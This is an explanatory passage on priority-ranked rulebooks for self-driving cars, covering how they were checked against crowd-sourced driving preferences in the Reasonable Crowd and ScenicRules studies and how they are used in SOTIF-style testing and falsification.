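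The dataset has 92 traffic scenarios and 576 realizations, or about six ways of driving through each scenario. Annotators hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched videos of two realizations and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. Sixty-five people made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs, an average of about 24 per pair. To qualify, they had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America, have a good record on the marketplace and pass a test with easy pairs.

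The researchers built some scenarios by hand and selected others from the output of a traffic simulator, looking for cases that force a trade-off between rules. On average, the car breaks four of the rulebook's 14 rules, and it breaks none in only about 4% of realizations. The test therefore mostly compares drives that break at least one rule. Priorities matter most in these comparisons, but the results don't show how often the rulebook would be right in ordinary traffic.

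### From votes to labels

The annotators often disagreed about which video to choose. In 763 of the 1,682 pairs, more than 90% of them chose the same one, but in 180 pairs the vote was 60 to 40 or closer. To test a model, the researchers needed a single correct answer for each pair.

They did not simply take the majority vote. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each realization a score based on all its comparisons. If *x* and *y* have scores *s* and *t*, the probability that a person prefers *x* is

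e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*t*).

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The method fits the scores to all the votes, and the realization with the higher score counts as the correct answer for the pair.

This answer can differ from the majority vote. Suppose that 20 people judge each pair of three realizations:

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
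| *x*, *y* | 11 | 9 |
| *x*, *z* | 12 | 8 |
| *y*, *z* | 18 | 2 |

A narrow majority prefers *x* to *y*. But *y* wins 27 votes in total and *x* only 23, because *y* does much better than *x* against *z*. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry scores have the same order as these totals, so *y* is labelled as better.

Using scores reduces the influence of a few stray votes. It also prevents cycles among the labels within a scenario, which can occur with majority votes. This slightly favors rulebooks, whose preferences can't form cycles either.

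### Fourteen rules against the crowd

The experts' rules cover the following:

- collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and collisions with vehicles
- staying in the drivable area, on the correct side of the road and in the lane
- clearance from pedestrians on the road, pedestrians off the road, parked cars, and vehicles to the left, to the right and in front
- slowing visibly for a person in the car's path, and yielding to vehicles with the right of way
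- the speed limit

The lane rule counts every crossing of a lane boundary, even a legal one, so an ordinary lane change breaks it. The rule about slowing visibly concerns how safe other people feel, and a car can break it while leaving them enough room.

The experts left only four of the 91 pairs among the fourteen rules incomparable. They did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right, or clearance from pedestrians on the road against clearance from those off it. They also did not rank clearance in front against either the speed limit or lane keeping.

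The rulebook ranked neither realization above the other in 118 of the 1,682 pairs, or 7%. In most of these pairs, left and right clearance were the most important rules the car broke. In others, neither realization broke any rule. Helou and colleagues call these pairs incomparable too, although they tie by the original definition.

The rulebook's ranking matched the labels on 78.9% of the remaining 1,564 pairs, or about 1,234. Counting the 118 unranked pairs as failures would lower the figure to about 73%.

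People can still prefer one of two realizations that a rulebook leaves unranked. In one such pair, the car had to pass between vehicles, and the two realizations divided the space differently. Eleven of 14 annotators chose the one that passed closer to the vehicle on the right, with more room on the left. Unlike most of these annotators, the experts may have considered the two sides equally important.

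The learned models in the study give an answer for every pair, so Helou and colleagues needed the rulebook to do the same. For pairs where it gave no verdict, they added a decision tree, which gives an answer through a short series of yes/no questions about the violation scores. They trained the tree on the annotators' preferences and limited it to four levels so that people could still follow it. The rulebook and tree together agreed with the labels on 78.4% of all pairs. Given the two percentages, the tree must have been right on roughly 70% of the pairs that the rulebook left open.

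### Comparison with learned models

Every learned model received the same 14 numbers for each pair, which were the differences between the two realizations' scores on each rule. The researchers divided the scenarios into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated the procedure ten times.

| Model | All pairs | Vote 60–40 or closer | Over 90% agreement | Annotators who did better |
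|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% | 61.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% | 70.5% |
| Rulebook with tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% | 75.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% | 76.5% |

The random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, did best, but its decisions are hard to explain. The differences among the other three methods are small compared with each method's reported variation of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

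The logistic regression is especially relevant because it works as a weighted cost. It did only 0.7 points better than the rulebook with the tree, although it learned all its weights from this kind of data and the experts set their priorities without such data. Strict priorities therefore reduced agreement only slightly here. They also prevented a serious error described earlier, in which the regression and the random forest both ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle.

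The median annotator agreed with the labels on 84.1% of the pairs they judged. Helou and colleagues concluded that models using a small number of rules could perform about as well as human annotators. That slightly overstates the models' performance, since most annotators did better than even the random forest. However, the annotators had a small advantage because their own votes helped determine the labels.

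A model could also score higher than 84.1%. Suppose that ten people judge ten pairs, and each person is the lone dissenter on a different pair. Each person agrees with the majority 90% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority would score 100%. Chang and colleagues, who later used the same dataset, attributed a significant part of their rulebook's roughly 20% disagreement to variation among annotators. This variation explains errors on pairs where the vote was close, since small changes in the votes could reverse those labels, but not errors on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The rulebook with the tree was wrong on 13.2% of the pairs with near-unanimous votes, or about 100 pairs, roughly a quarter of all its errors.

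The learned models also tended to be less confident on pairs that divided the annotators. The correlation between confidence and agreement was 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest. This is an advantage over a rulebook, which gives the same kind of verdict for obvious and contentious choices.

### Rules that the annotators called into question

Some of the disagreements revealed specific weaknesses in the rules. Helou and colleagues discuss four, and each calls for a different repair.

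In the first case, the car passed pedestrians who were off the road. In one realization, it changed lanes to keep the required distance, and in the other, it passed closer than that. All 14 annotators preferred the second. The researchers concluded that the required distance might be too large and that people considered the lane change overcautious.

The second case involved pedestrians on the road. Here 33 of 34 annotators preferred a slow car to a much faster one, although the slow car had the worse clearance score. The required distance already increased with speed, but apparently not by enough. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a car at 3 m/s leaves 0.8 meters and a car at 12 m/s leaves 1.8 meters:

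| Required distance | Shortfall at 3 m/s | Shortfall at 12 m/s | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m + 0.1 m for each m/s | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | fast car |
| 1 m + 0.2 m for each m/s | 0.8 m | 1.6 m | slow car |

The third weakness was that the rulebook had no rule about yielding to pedestrians at a crosswalk. The researchers noticed this from a pair of realizations in which 13 of 20 annotators preferred the same one. That is fairly weak evidence, but the case for the rule hardly depends on it, since traffic law generally protects people at crosswalks. The researchers also found that the rulebook needed rules about comfort.

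The last case concerned the rulebook's priorities. One realization came far too close to a vehicle on the right, while the other went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked the first higher because it prioritizes driving on the correct side over clearance on the right, but all 14 annotators chose the second.

Reversing the two rules would be a poor remedy, because the car might then drive far into the oncoming lane to gain a few centimeters on the right. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of the more important rule if it is below a threshold learned from data. This is the acceptable range described earlier. For driving on the wrong side, the threshold would have to depend on oncoming traffic, because half a meter over the line is much more dangerous when a truck is approaching.

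Helou and colleagues did not test a revised rulebook, so the 2021 study doesn't show how much these repairs would have improved agreement.

### Ranking groups of rules

In 2026, Chang and colleagues used Reasonable Crowd to check the rulebook in their ScenicRules benchmark. The benchmark has 19 rules, which they note could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. To make choosing an order manageable, they introduced the Hierarchical Rulebook, which sorts the rules into groups and ranks the groups. Every rule in a higher-ranked group is more important than every rule in a lower-ranked one. Each group is itself a small rulebook, with its own priorities among its rules.

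There are seven groups:

| Group | Purpose of its rules |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | prevent direct harm to road users |
| Road compliance | keep the car where the road layout allows |
| Safety-enhancing | make traffic safer and smoother, for example through clearance |
| Social interpretability | make the car predictable to others |
| Precautionary | reduce risks that may develop later |
| Progress | reach the destination |
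| Passenger comfort | keep the ride smooth |

There are only 5,040 ways to rank seven groups, and a person can understand and debate any one of them. Grouping the rules also makes it easier to adapt the priorities to a situation. For example, progress may rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, so that it can drive against the flow of traffic. If a car's brakes work poorly, the precautionary and safety-enhancing groups can move up.

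Grouping rules is convenient but doesn't allow any new kind of ranking. Once the groups are in order, someone could write out the same priorities rule by rule as an ordinary rulebook. All the rules in a group have to change priority together, so a city that wants to raise one clearance rule has to take it out of its group or raise the others with it.

Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of the comparison with human judgements because of limitations in the dataset. They ranked the other five groups in the order of the table, with safety-critical rules first. This fixed rulebook agreed with the labels 80.9% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the 2021 rulebook with its tree and 82.3% for the random forest.

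The improvement over the earlier rulebook is encouraging but small, and the reported margins of ±1.8 and ±2.8 points overlap. It also can't be credited to the grouping, since the two rulebooks differ in their rules and formulas as well as their priorities. Chang and colleagues write that they designed their rulebook independently of the dataset, but by then the dataset and the lessons Helou and colleagues drew from it had been public for years.

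It is also unclear how the researchers counted pairs that their rulebook left unranked. ScenicRules' *Rulebooks* explains that the software can report that one trajectory is better, that the two are equal or that they are "noncomparable". ScenicRules' *Evaluation against Human Preferences* defines accuracy as the percentage of pairs decided by people that the rulebook predicts correctly. Read literally, this definition counts every unranked pair as an error. But the same page lists incomparable pairs as a separate result, so the researchers may have excluded them. In that case, the figure to compare with 80.9% would be the earlier rulebook's 78.9%.

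Chang and colleagues argue that including progress and comfort would not have lowered the result, because these groups rank last. This is true of pairs that the other rules already decide, since the theorem about adding rules at the bottom guarantees that their order would not change. Breaking ties cannot lower the percentage if ties count as errors, but it could if ties are excluded, because the new rules might break them wrongly.

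### Tuning to people's choices

Chang and colleagues then tried adjusting the rulebook to the annotators' preferences in two ways. The first changed numbers in the rules, such as clearance thresholds. Their algorithm starts with the most important rule, tries several values for its threshold, keeps the value that best matches the annotators' preferences and moves on to the next rule. It works in this order because more important rules have more influence on the verdicts.

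Tuning the thresholds raised agreement from 80.9% to 81.8%, a gain well within the reported margin of ±2.0. The researchers split the scenarios into training and test sets as the 2021 study did, and their documentation describes tuning on the training set, so the 81.8% should reflect scenarios that the algorithm hadn't seen. Better thresholds may still fix individual errors, such as the overcautious lane change, but they made little difference to overall agreement.

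The second method changed the priorities. The researchers kept the safety-critical group at the top and looked for the best order of the other four groups in each scenario. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Begin with the default order and measure its agreement with the labels.
2. Try swapping each pair of groups, and measure the agreement again each time.
3. Keep the swap that improves agreement the most.
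4. Repeat until no swap helps.

With a separate order for every scenario, agreement rose to 85.08% when the algorithm could swap only neighboring groups and to 85.97% when it could swap any two. An exhaustive search also reached 85.97%. Matching that search is a modest achievement, because four groups have only 24 possible orders and a computer can easily try them all.

These figures predict future agreement much less reliably than the earlier ones. The documentation says in general terms that the optimization uses the training split, but Chang and colleagues describe building a rulebook for each scenario in the dataset and report no separate test pairs for this experiment. The exhaustive search finds the best accuracy that any order can achieve, which requires knowing the labels. The 85 to 86% therefore appears to measure how closely the priorities can fit judgements that are already known.

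A good fit is easy to get because each scenario has only about 18 labeled pairs on average, and the algorithm can choose whichever of 24 orders fits them best. The five-point gain over the default corresponds to about 84 pairs, or less than one extra pair per scenario. Some of that gain may reflect real differences between situations, as Chang and colleagues conclude, but some is probably chance.

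A fairer test would hold out some pairs from each scenario during tuning and measure agreement on them afterward. That would still not be enough for a car on the road, which meets new scenarios that nobody has voted on. The car would need a rule for recognizing which situations call for which priorities, and that rule should be tested on scenarios outside the training data.

### Pedestrians who walk toward the car

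In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default rulebook favors evasive maneuvers, such as changing lanes, because clearance belongs to the safety-enhancing group, which ranks above social interpretability. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the rulebook tuned for this scenario puts social interpretability first.

Chang and colleagues suggest that responsibility may explain the preference. The pedestrians caused the lack of clearance, so people didn't expect the car to swerve. A rulebook could then distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause, much as Censi and colleagues did with collisions in the Renault Zoe experiment.

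The two remedies would lead to different behavior in other scenarios. Suppose the car's own path takes it too close to someone who is standing still. With the reversed priorities, the car holds its course, because being predictable outranks leaving more room. If the rulebook separates violations by cause, this violation is the car's responsibility and the car moves over. The votes in the original scenario fit both remedies equally well, so they can't determine which is right.

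Another, simpler explanation is that the annotators compared videos of complete realizations, so they could see whether holding course ended well. A planner has to choose before it knows whether one of the pedestrians will stumble. People who watch a close but harmless pass may call it reasonable and still want a car to leave more room as a precaution. The annotators' answers therefore don't show how much risk they would accept in a plan.

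### Changing the formulas

Chang and colleagues also kept the priorities fixed and replaced one formula at a time. They tried three alternatives on the whole dataset:

- Vehicle clearance adds up the shortfalls over time instead of using the worst moment.
- The software decides whether another vehicle is in front, to the left or to the right from the direction the car is pointing, instead of from the path the car will take.
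- The rule about the correct side of the road considers only the center of the car, instead of its whole outline.

| Formula | Agreement with labels | Changed preferences | Changed deciding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Sum of clearance shortfalls | 70.80% | 292 | 380 |
| Position relative to the car's heading | 78.35% | 171 | 584 |
| Center of the car only | 79.07% | 68 | 171 |

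Adding up the clearance shortfalls, instead of counting only the worst moment, lowered agreement by about ten points, twice as much as the best scenario-specific priorities raised it. People may object more to one very close pass than to a long period slightly inside the required distance, which would explain the drop. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the result might be different for another required distance.

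On a bend, a vehicle farther along the car's own lane may be to the left of where the car is currently pointing, so under the second alternative the software assigns it to a different clearance rule. This changed the rulebook's preference in 171 pairs and the deciding rule in 584. In at least 413 pairs, the preference stayed the same but a different rule decided it.

The main attraction of a rulebook is that it can explain a decision, but the explanation can depend on how a rule's terms are defined. An engineer might tell an investigator that the car rejected a trajectory because it came too close to a vehicle in front. With another plausible definition of "in front", the engineer would instead cite clearance on the left, or some other rule entirely. Agreement with people's choices can't show which explanation is better, because the annotators recorded only which video they preferred. Helou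 and colleagues recommend that future annotators also comment on each choice, although mainly to improve the quality of the answers.

### Limits of agreement as a test

Helou and colleagues acknowledge that speed and comfort are hard to judge from simulated videos, so low agreement on these might be due to the videos as much as the rules. The videos also didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, so an annotator who voted for a trajectory that hit someone may have missed the impact.

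Other road users in the videos followed fixed paths whatever the car did. If the car cut in, the driver behind did not react, whereas a real driver might brake hard and viewers would see the effect. This made it especially hard to judge rules about yielding, which concern whether the car forces others to change course.

The dataset also covers a narrow range of scenes, with two simple environments in sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Annotators had to have driving experience in North America, so their choices can't show whether a rulebook suits driving customs in Singapore or Italy. The results for both rulebooks come from the same scenes, so the second result doesn't extend the evidence to new conditions.

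The percentage of correct pairs also gives every error the same weight. About 14% of the pairs in Reasonable Crowd involve a collision. A model that got all of those wrong and all the others right would score about 86%, as high as the best tuned rulebook. Anyone choosing a model for a real car would want separate results for pairs involving collisions, especially those involving pedestrians.

Even perfect agreement would show only that a rulebook reproduces the preferences of a particular group. People may tolerate illegal or unsafe habits, and their choices about whom a car should endanger may reflect prejudice. In the overcautious lane change, a mild example, all 14 annotators thought the car could pass closer to the pedestrians, but the annotators were not the people at risk. Their votes are a good reason for the experts to reconsider the required distance, alongside evidence about how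 often people step off the curb and how badly a passing car would injure them.

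## Testing driving software against a rulebook

A rulebook can judge driving software that was built without one, because its rules score only what happens on the road. A tester records or simulates a drive and scores it on each rule. A fair test also has to compare the drive with what the car could have done instead, because a list of broken rules isn't enough to tell whether the software drove well. If a car crossed a solid line, the software may have chosen badly, or it may have had no better option.

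### Looking for a better trajectory

Xiao and colleagues turned their control method, which relaxes less important rules before more important ones, into a test of this kind. Given a recorded trajectory, the test has four steps:

1. Score the trajectory on every rule. If it breaks none, it passes.
2. Otherwise, find the most important class of rules that it breaks.
3. Have the controller search for another trajectory through the same scene. The controller may relax that class and any less important ones, but it has to satisfy all the rules above them.
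4. If the search finds a better trajectory, the recorded one fails. If it doesn't, the recorded one passes.

One trajectory is better than another if the most important class of rules it breaks is less important than the other's. If that class is the same for both, the trajectory with the lower worst score in it is better. If those scores are also equal, the original paper treated the two trajectories as equivalent, however badly one of them broke less important rules. The longer version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), goes on to compare the less important classes.

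In one example, a car drives along a street with a moving car, two parked cars and two pedestrians. The researchers drew the trajectory to be tested by hand, and the controller found an alternative:

| Rule | Tested trajectory | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance from pedestrians (most important) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Clearance from moving vehicles | 0.22 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0.23 | 0.124 |
| Minimum speed (least important) | 0 | 0.111 |

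The alternative is too slow for part of the way, but it satisfies both clearance rules, so the tested trajectory fails. The alternative doesn't have to be optimal. This one isn't, because the controller had already found a higher-ranked trajectory for the same street that broke only the minimum-speed rule.

The test can be strict enough to fail a trajectory that many people would prefer to the alternative. In another scene, the tested trajectory scored 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles and 0.025 on lane keeping. It failed because the controller found an alternative with full clearance, although that alternative scored 0.028 on lane keeping and 0.742 on minimum speed. If a stationary car scores 1, a score of 0.742 is equivalent to driving at about a quarter of the minimum speed throughout.

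Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the test could fail too many drives if a slightly better alternative is enough to fail one. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" that would prompt a closer look. All three of their hand-drawn trajectories failed, so the examples don't show how the test treats good driving.

### What a pass or a fail proves

When a trajectory fails, the tester can produce the better one for others to check. A pass shows only that this controller found nothing better. The controller can miss good trajectories because it plans one time step at a time, covers vehicles with oversized disks, and tries to follow the middle of the car's initial lane. Its success also depends on careful tuning.

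A stronger search could therefore turn a pass into a fail. The branch-and-bound algorithm described earlier would make a pass stronger evidence, because it can rule out whole regions of plans, though only within the set of plans it covers.

A failed test is also limited evidence against the software. The controller has everyone else's future positions in advance and treats them as unaffected by what the car does. In the longer paper, Xiao and colleagues gave another planner the same priorities but only information from within 20 meters of the car. In one scene it stopped behind a parked vehicle, while the search with full information found a way past. The stop would probably fail the test, even though the planner had followed the priorities as well as it could with the information it had. A fairer search would use only the information available to the car at the time, but the tester would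 then need access to the car's internal data.

### The safety standard for intended functionality

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. A self-driving car can also be dangerous when nothing malfunctions, because its design handles some situation badly. ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 specification, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in 2022.

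The SOTIF process starts with a description of what each function should do. For an airbag, it may be enough to say that it should inflate in a moderate or severe crash. City driving involves far too many situations to list this way. In *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2020), working at the joint venture that became Motional, use a rulebook as the functional description of path planning. They do so because a rulebook can rank the trajectories in any situation without a separate entry for each one. They say this covers most of what the specification requires in a functional description.

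Their example has three rules. Clearance is the most important, followed by staying in the lane and then by reaching the goal in zero time. No car can obey the last rule, but its score favors faster trips. A parked car stands in the lane, and the goal is just beyond it:

| Trajectory | Enough clearance | Stays in a wide lane | Stays in a narrow lane | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stop behind the parked car | yes | yes | yes | no |
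| *b*: drive straight past | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *c*: move left and pass | yes | yes | no | yes |

The rulebook ranks the trajectories, from best to worst, *c*, *a*, *b* in the wide lane and *a*, *c*, *b* in the narrow one. So the same three rules make the car pass in the wide lane but wait forever in the narrow one. If the engineers don't want it to wait, they can change the specification before building anything, for example by requiring less clearance at low speed.

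Collin and colleagues suggest that a car might pass a test if it breaks neither the clearance rule nor the lane rule. Checking this is much simpler than searching for a better trajectory, but it can wrongly pass or fail a car. A car that stops forever in the wide lane passes, although it could have driven on without breaking either rule. A car that leaves its lane to avoid a child fails, even if every other option was worse.

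The specification distinguishes verification, which mainly concerns known dangerous scenarios, from validation, which mainly concerns unknown ones. Collin and colleagues suggest using the number and priority of broken rules to identify difficult scenarios during validation, so engineers can concentrate on them. Frequent clearance violations could also reveal a problem long before a crash does. The researchers assume the car perceives its surroundings perfectly, and state that a rulebook alone can't demonstrate safety.

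It is debatable whether ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers obeying traffic rules. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) classes it as "behavioral safety", separate from SOTIF, and expresses doubt that the final standard would include it. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) raises a different problem. ISO 21448 requires a traceable specification, but a rulebook contains priorities without the assumptions behind them. Its writers would have to document separately why, for example, staying in the lane outranks making progress on a certain kind of road.

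Collin and colleagues cite a 2019 technical reference from Singapore's standards council that acknowledges that traffic rules can conflict and recommends ranking them in a hierarchy to minimize violations.

### Searching for failures

Testers can look for unknown dangers through falsification, an automated search for simulated situations in which the driving software breaks its requirements. They describe a scenario with adjustable parameters, such as the speed of an oncoming car. An algorithm chooses values, runs the simulation, scores the drive and uses the score to choose the next values. A drive that breaks a requirement is called a counterexample.

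Testing against several rules requires a way to decide which of two failures is worse, and a rulebook provides one by ranking trajectories. A falsification algorithm uses this ranking to search for situations that lead to the worst trajectories, while a planner uses it to search for the best one.

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, guided such a search with a rulebook. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios, and VerifAI is a toolkit that searches them for failures. The algorithm divides the range of each parameter into buckets and tries each bucket once. It then has to balance returning to buckets that produced failures against exploring others. With a single rule, it picks the bucket with the highest value of

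share of runs that failed + √(2 × ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of runs and *n* is the number from that bucket. After 100 runs, a bucket with 50 runs and a 40% failure rate has a value of about 0.83. A bucket with only 5 runs, one of which failed, has a value of about 1.56, so the algorithm tries that one next.

With a rulebook, the algorithm keeps the worst counterexamples found so far and favors the buckets they came from. When it finds a worse one, it discards any that rank as less severe. If the rulebook can't rank two counterexamples against each other, the algorithm keeps both.

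The researchers tested this at a simulated intersection, where a car had to stay at least 5 meters from each of five other vehicles. They counted how many of these five rules the search could make the car break:

| Rulebook | One simulation at a time | Five in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| No priorities | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| With priorities | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Priorities helped, but the experiment was small, with one reported result per setting. The five rules also differed only in the vehicle involved, so ranking them had no real safety meaning and just gave the search an order in which to build up failures.

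Discarding less severe counterexamples also loses useful information. Suppose the search finds a drive that breaks the four lesser rules, and then one that breaks only the top rule. The algorithm keeps no record of where the first came from, although combining the two might have led to a drive that breaks all five. Chang, Xu and colleagues therefore add each drive's error value, the weighted count of broken rules described earlier, to a running total for its buckets.

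In eight of ten test segments, the new algorithm produced a higher average error value than the older one, so it found serious failures more often. But it found no worse failures, since the highest error value was the same for both algorithms in every segment. A method that spread its samples evenly and ignored the results also reached these highest values.

Chang, Xu and colleagues also let the priorities change during a drive. When a car approaches an obstruction, lane keeping comes first until the car is near, and then avoiding the obstruction takes priority. When each stage was searched separately, 31.3% of the first-stage samples were counterexamples, compared with 5.7% under a single fixed rulebook. The disadvantage is that each stage has its own ranking, so no single rulebook ranks complete drives.

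### The ScenicRules tests

The ScenicRules benchmark applies falsification to 227 scenarios. Of the 200 common ones, half involve two other vehicles and half also include a pedestrian. Chang and colleagues selected them from 4,848 possible combinations of maneuvers and positions by repeatedly adding the scenario least like those already chosen. Every scenario they left out differs from a chosen one in at most two features, such as one vehicle's starting position and its maneuver.

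The other 27 are near-accident scenarios based on collision reports published by the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenario programs from one-paragraph summaries, and people corrected them where necessary.

The researchers tested two simple driving agents in the MetaDrive simulator, with 30 runs per scenario. The rule-based agent follows a given path using a standard feedback controller. The learned agent is a neural network that MetaDrive's developers trained by reinforcement learning. Severity in the table is the error value on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the car broke every rule:

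| Scenarios | Agent | Runs that broke a rule | Average severity | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 0.979 |
| | learned | 96.9% | 0.134 | 0.995 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 0.979 |
| | learned | 97.7% | 0.161 | 0.933 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 0.999 |
| | learned | 96.5% | 0.252 | 0.979 |
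| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 0.658 |
| | learned | 92.7% | 0.105 | 0.657 |

The share of runs in which an agent broke a rule is a poor guide to how well it drove. In common scenarios with only vehicles, that share was 20 percentage points higher for the learned agent than for the rule-based agent, but their average severity was almost the same. In near-accidents with only vehicles, both agents broke a rule in nearly every run, but the rule-based agent's average severity was almost twice as high.

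The rates are high partly because one broken rule is enough to count as a failure, and the 19 rules include comfort and staying near the center of the lane. The search also deliberately looks for failures, so the rates don't show how often these agents would break rules in normal traffic. It adapts to each agent, so the two didn't face exactly the same situations.

Two runs of one scenario show why priority matters. The car is going straight through an intersection when an oncoming vehicle turns left across its path. In one run, the car fails to yield and hits the other vehicle. In the other, it avoids a collision by swerving, but leaves the drivable area and enters the wrong side of the road. Each run counts as one counterexample, although the benchmark's default priorities rank the collision as clearly worse.

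Average severity reflects the priority of the rules, but it can still hide differences between runs. If all the rules were ranked in a single order, breaking only the top rule would score about 0.5 and breaking only the third about 0.125. An average of 0.125 could therefore mean that the car broke the top rule in a quarter of its runs and no rules in the rest, or that it broke only the third rule in every run. The error value also ignores the size of each violation, so a tester would need the individual scores as well.

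The results also don't show which failures the agents could have avoided. Some near-accidents may leave the car no way to satisfy every rule. Testers could combine the two methods in this section, using falsification to find bad drives and then searching for a better trajectory in each one. That would separate poor driving from situations with no better option, although the second search could miss a better trajectory.

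### Missing rules and scripted traffic

Chang and colleagues say their set of rules is not exhaustive. Falsification can only find violations of rules in the set, and it has no rules about traffic lights, stop signs or right of way. A car could therefore run a red light at an empty intersection and still get a perfect score.

A crude rule can also produce false failures. Viswanadha and colleagues measured their 5-meter minimum distance between the vehicles' centers and treated violations as approximate collisions or near-collisions. But two cars side by side in neighboring 3.5-meter-wide lanes have centers only about 3.5 meters apart, so an ordinary pass would count as a failure.

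Assigning blame for crashes is also difficult. In a sample ScenicRules program, the other vehicles follow their lanes or planned paths at set speeds, with no instruction to brake for the tested car. One of them could cause a crash that a human driver would have prevented, and the benchmark's collision rule would count it against the tested car. Censi and colleagues avoided this by using separate rules for collisions that are the car's fault and those that others cause.

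A search that finds no failure doesn't show that none exists. If a dangerous combination of parameters occupies 1% of the possible range, 30 random samples have a 74% chance of missing it. A guided search may do better, but only if milder failures lead it toward that combination.

Failures in a simulator may not occur on a real road, and real cars may fail in ways that the simulator can't reproduce. Collin and colleagues therefore recommend combining scenario tests with statistics from actual driving. But it takes an enormous number of miles to measure the rate of events as rare as fatal crashes.
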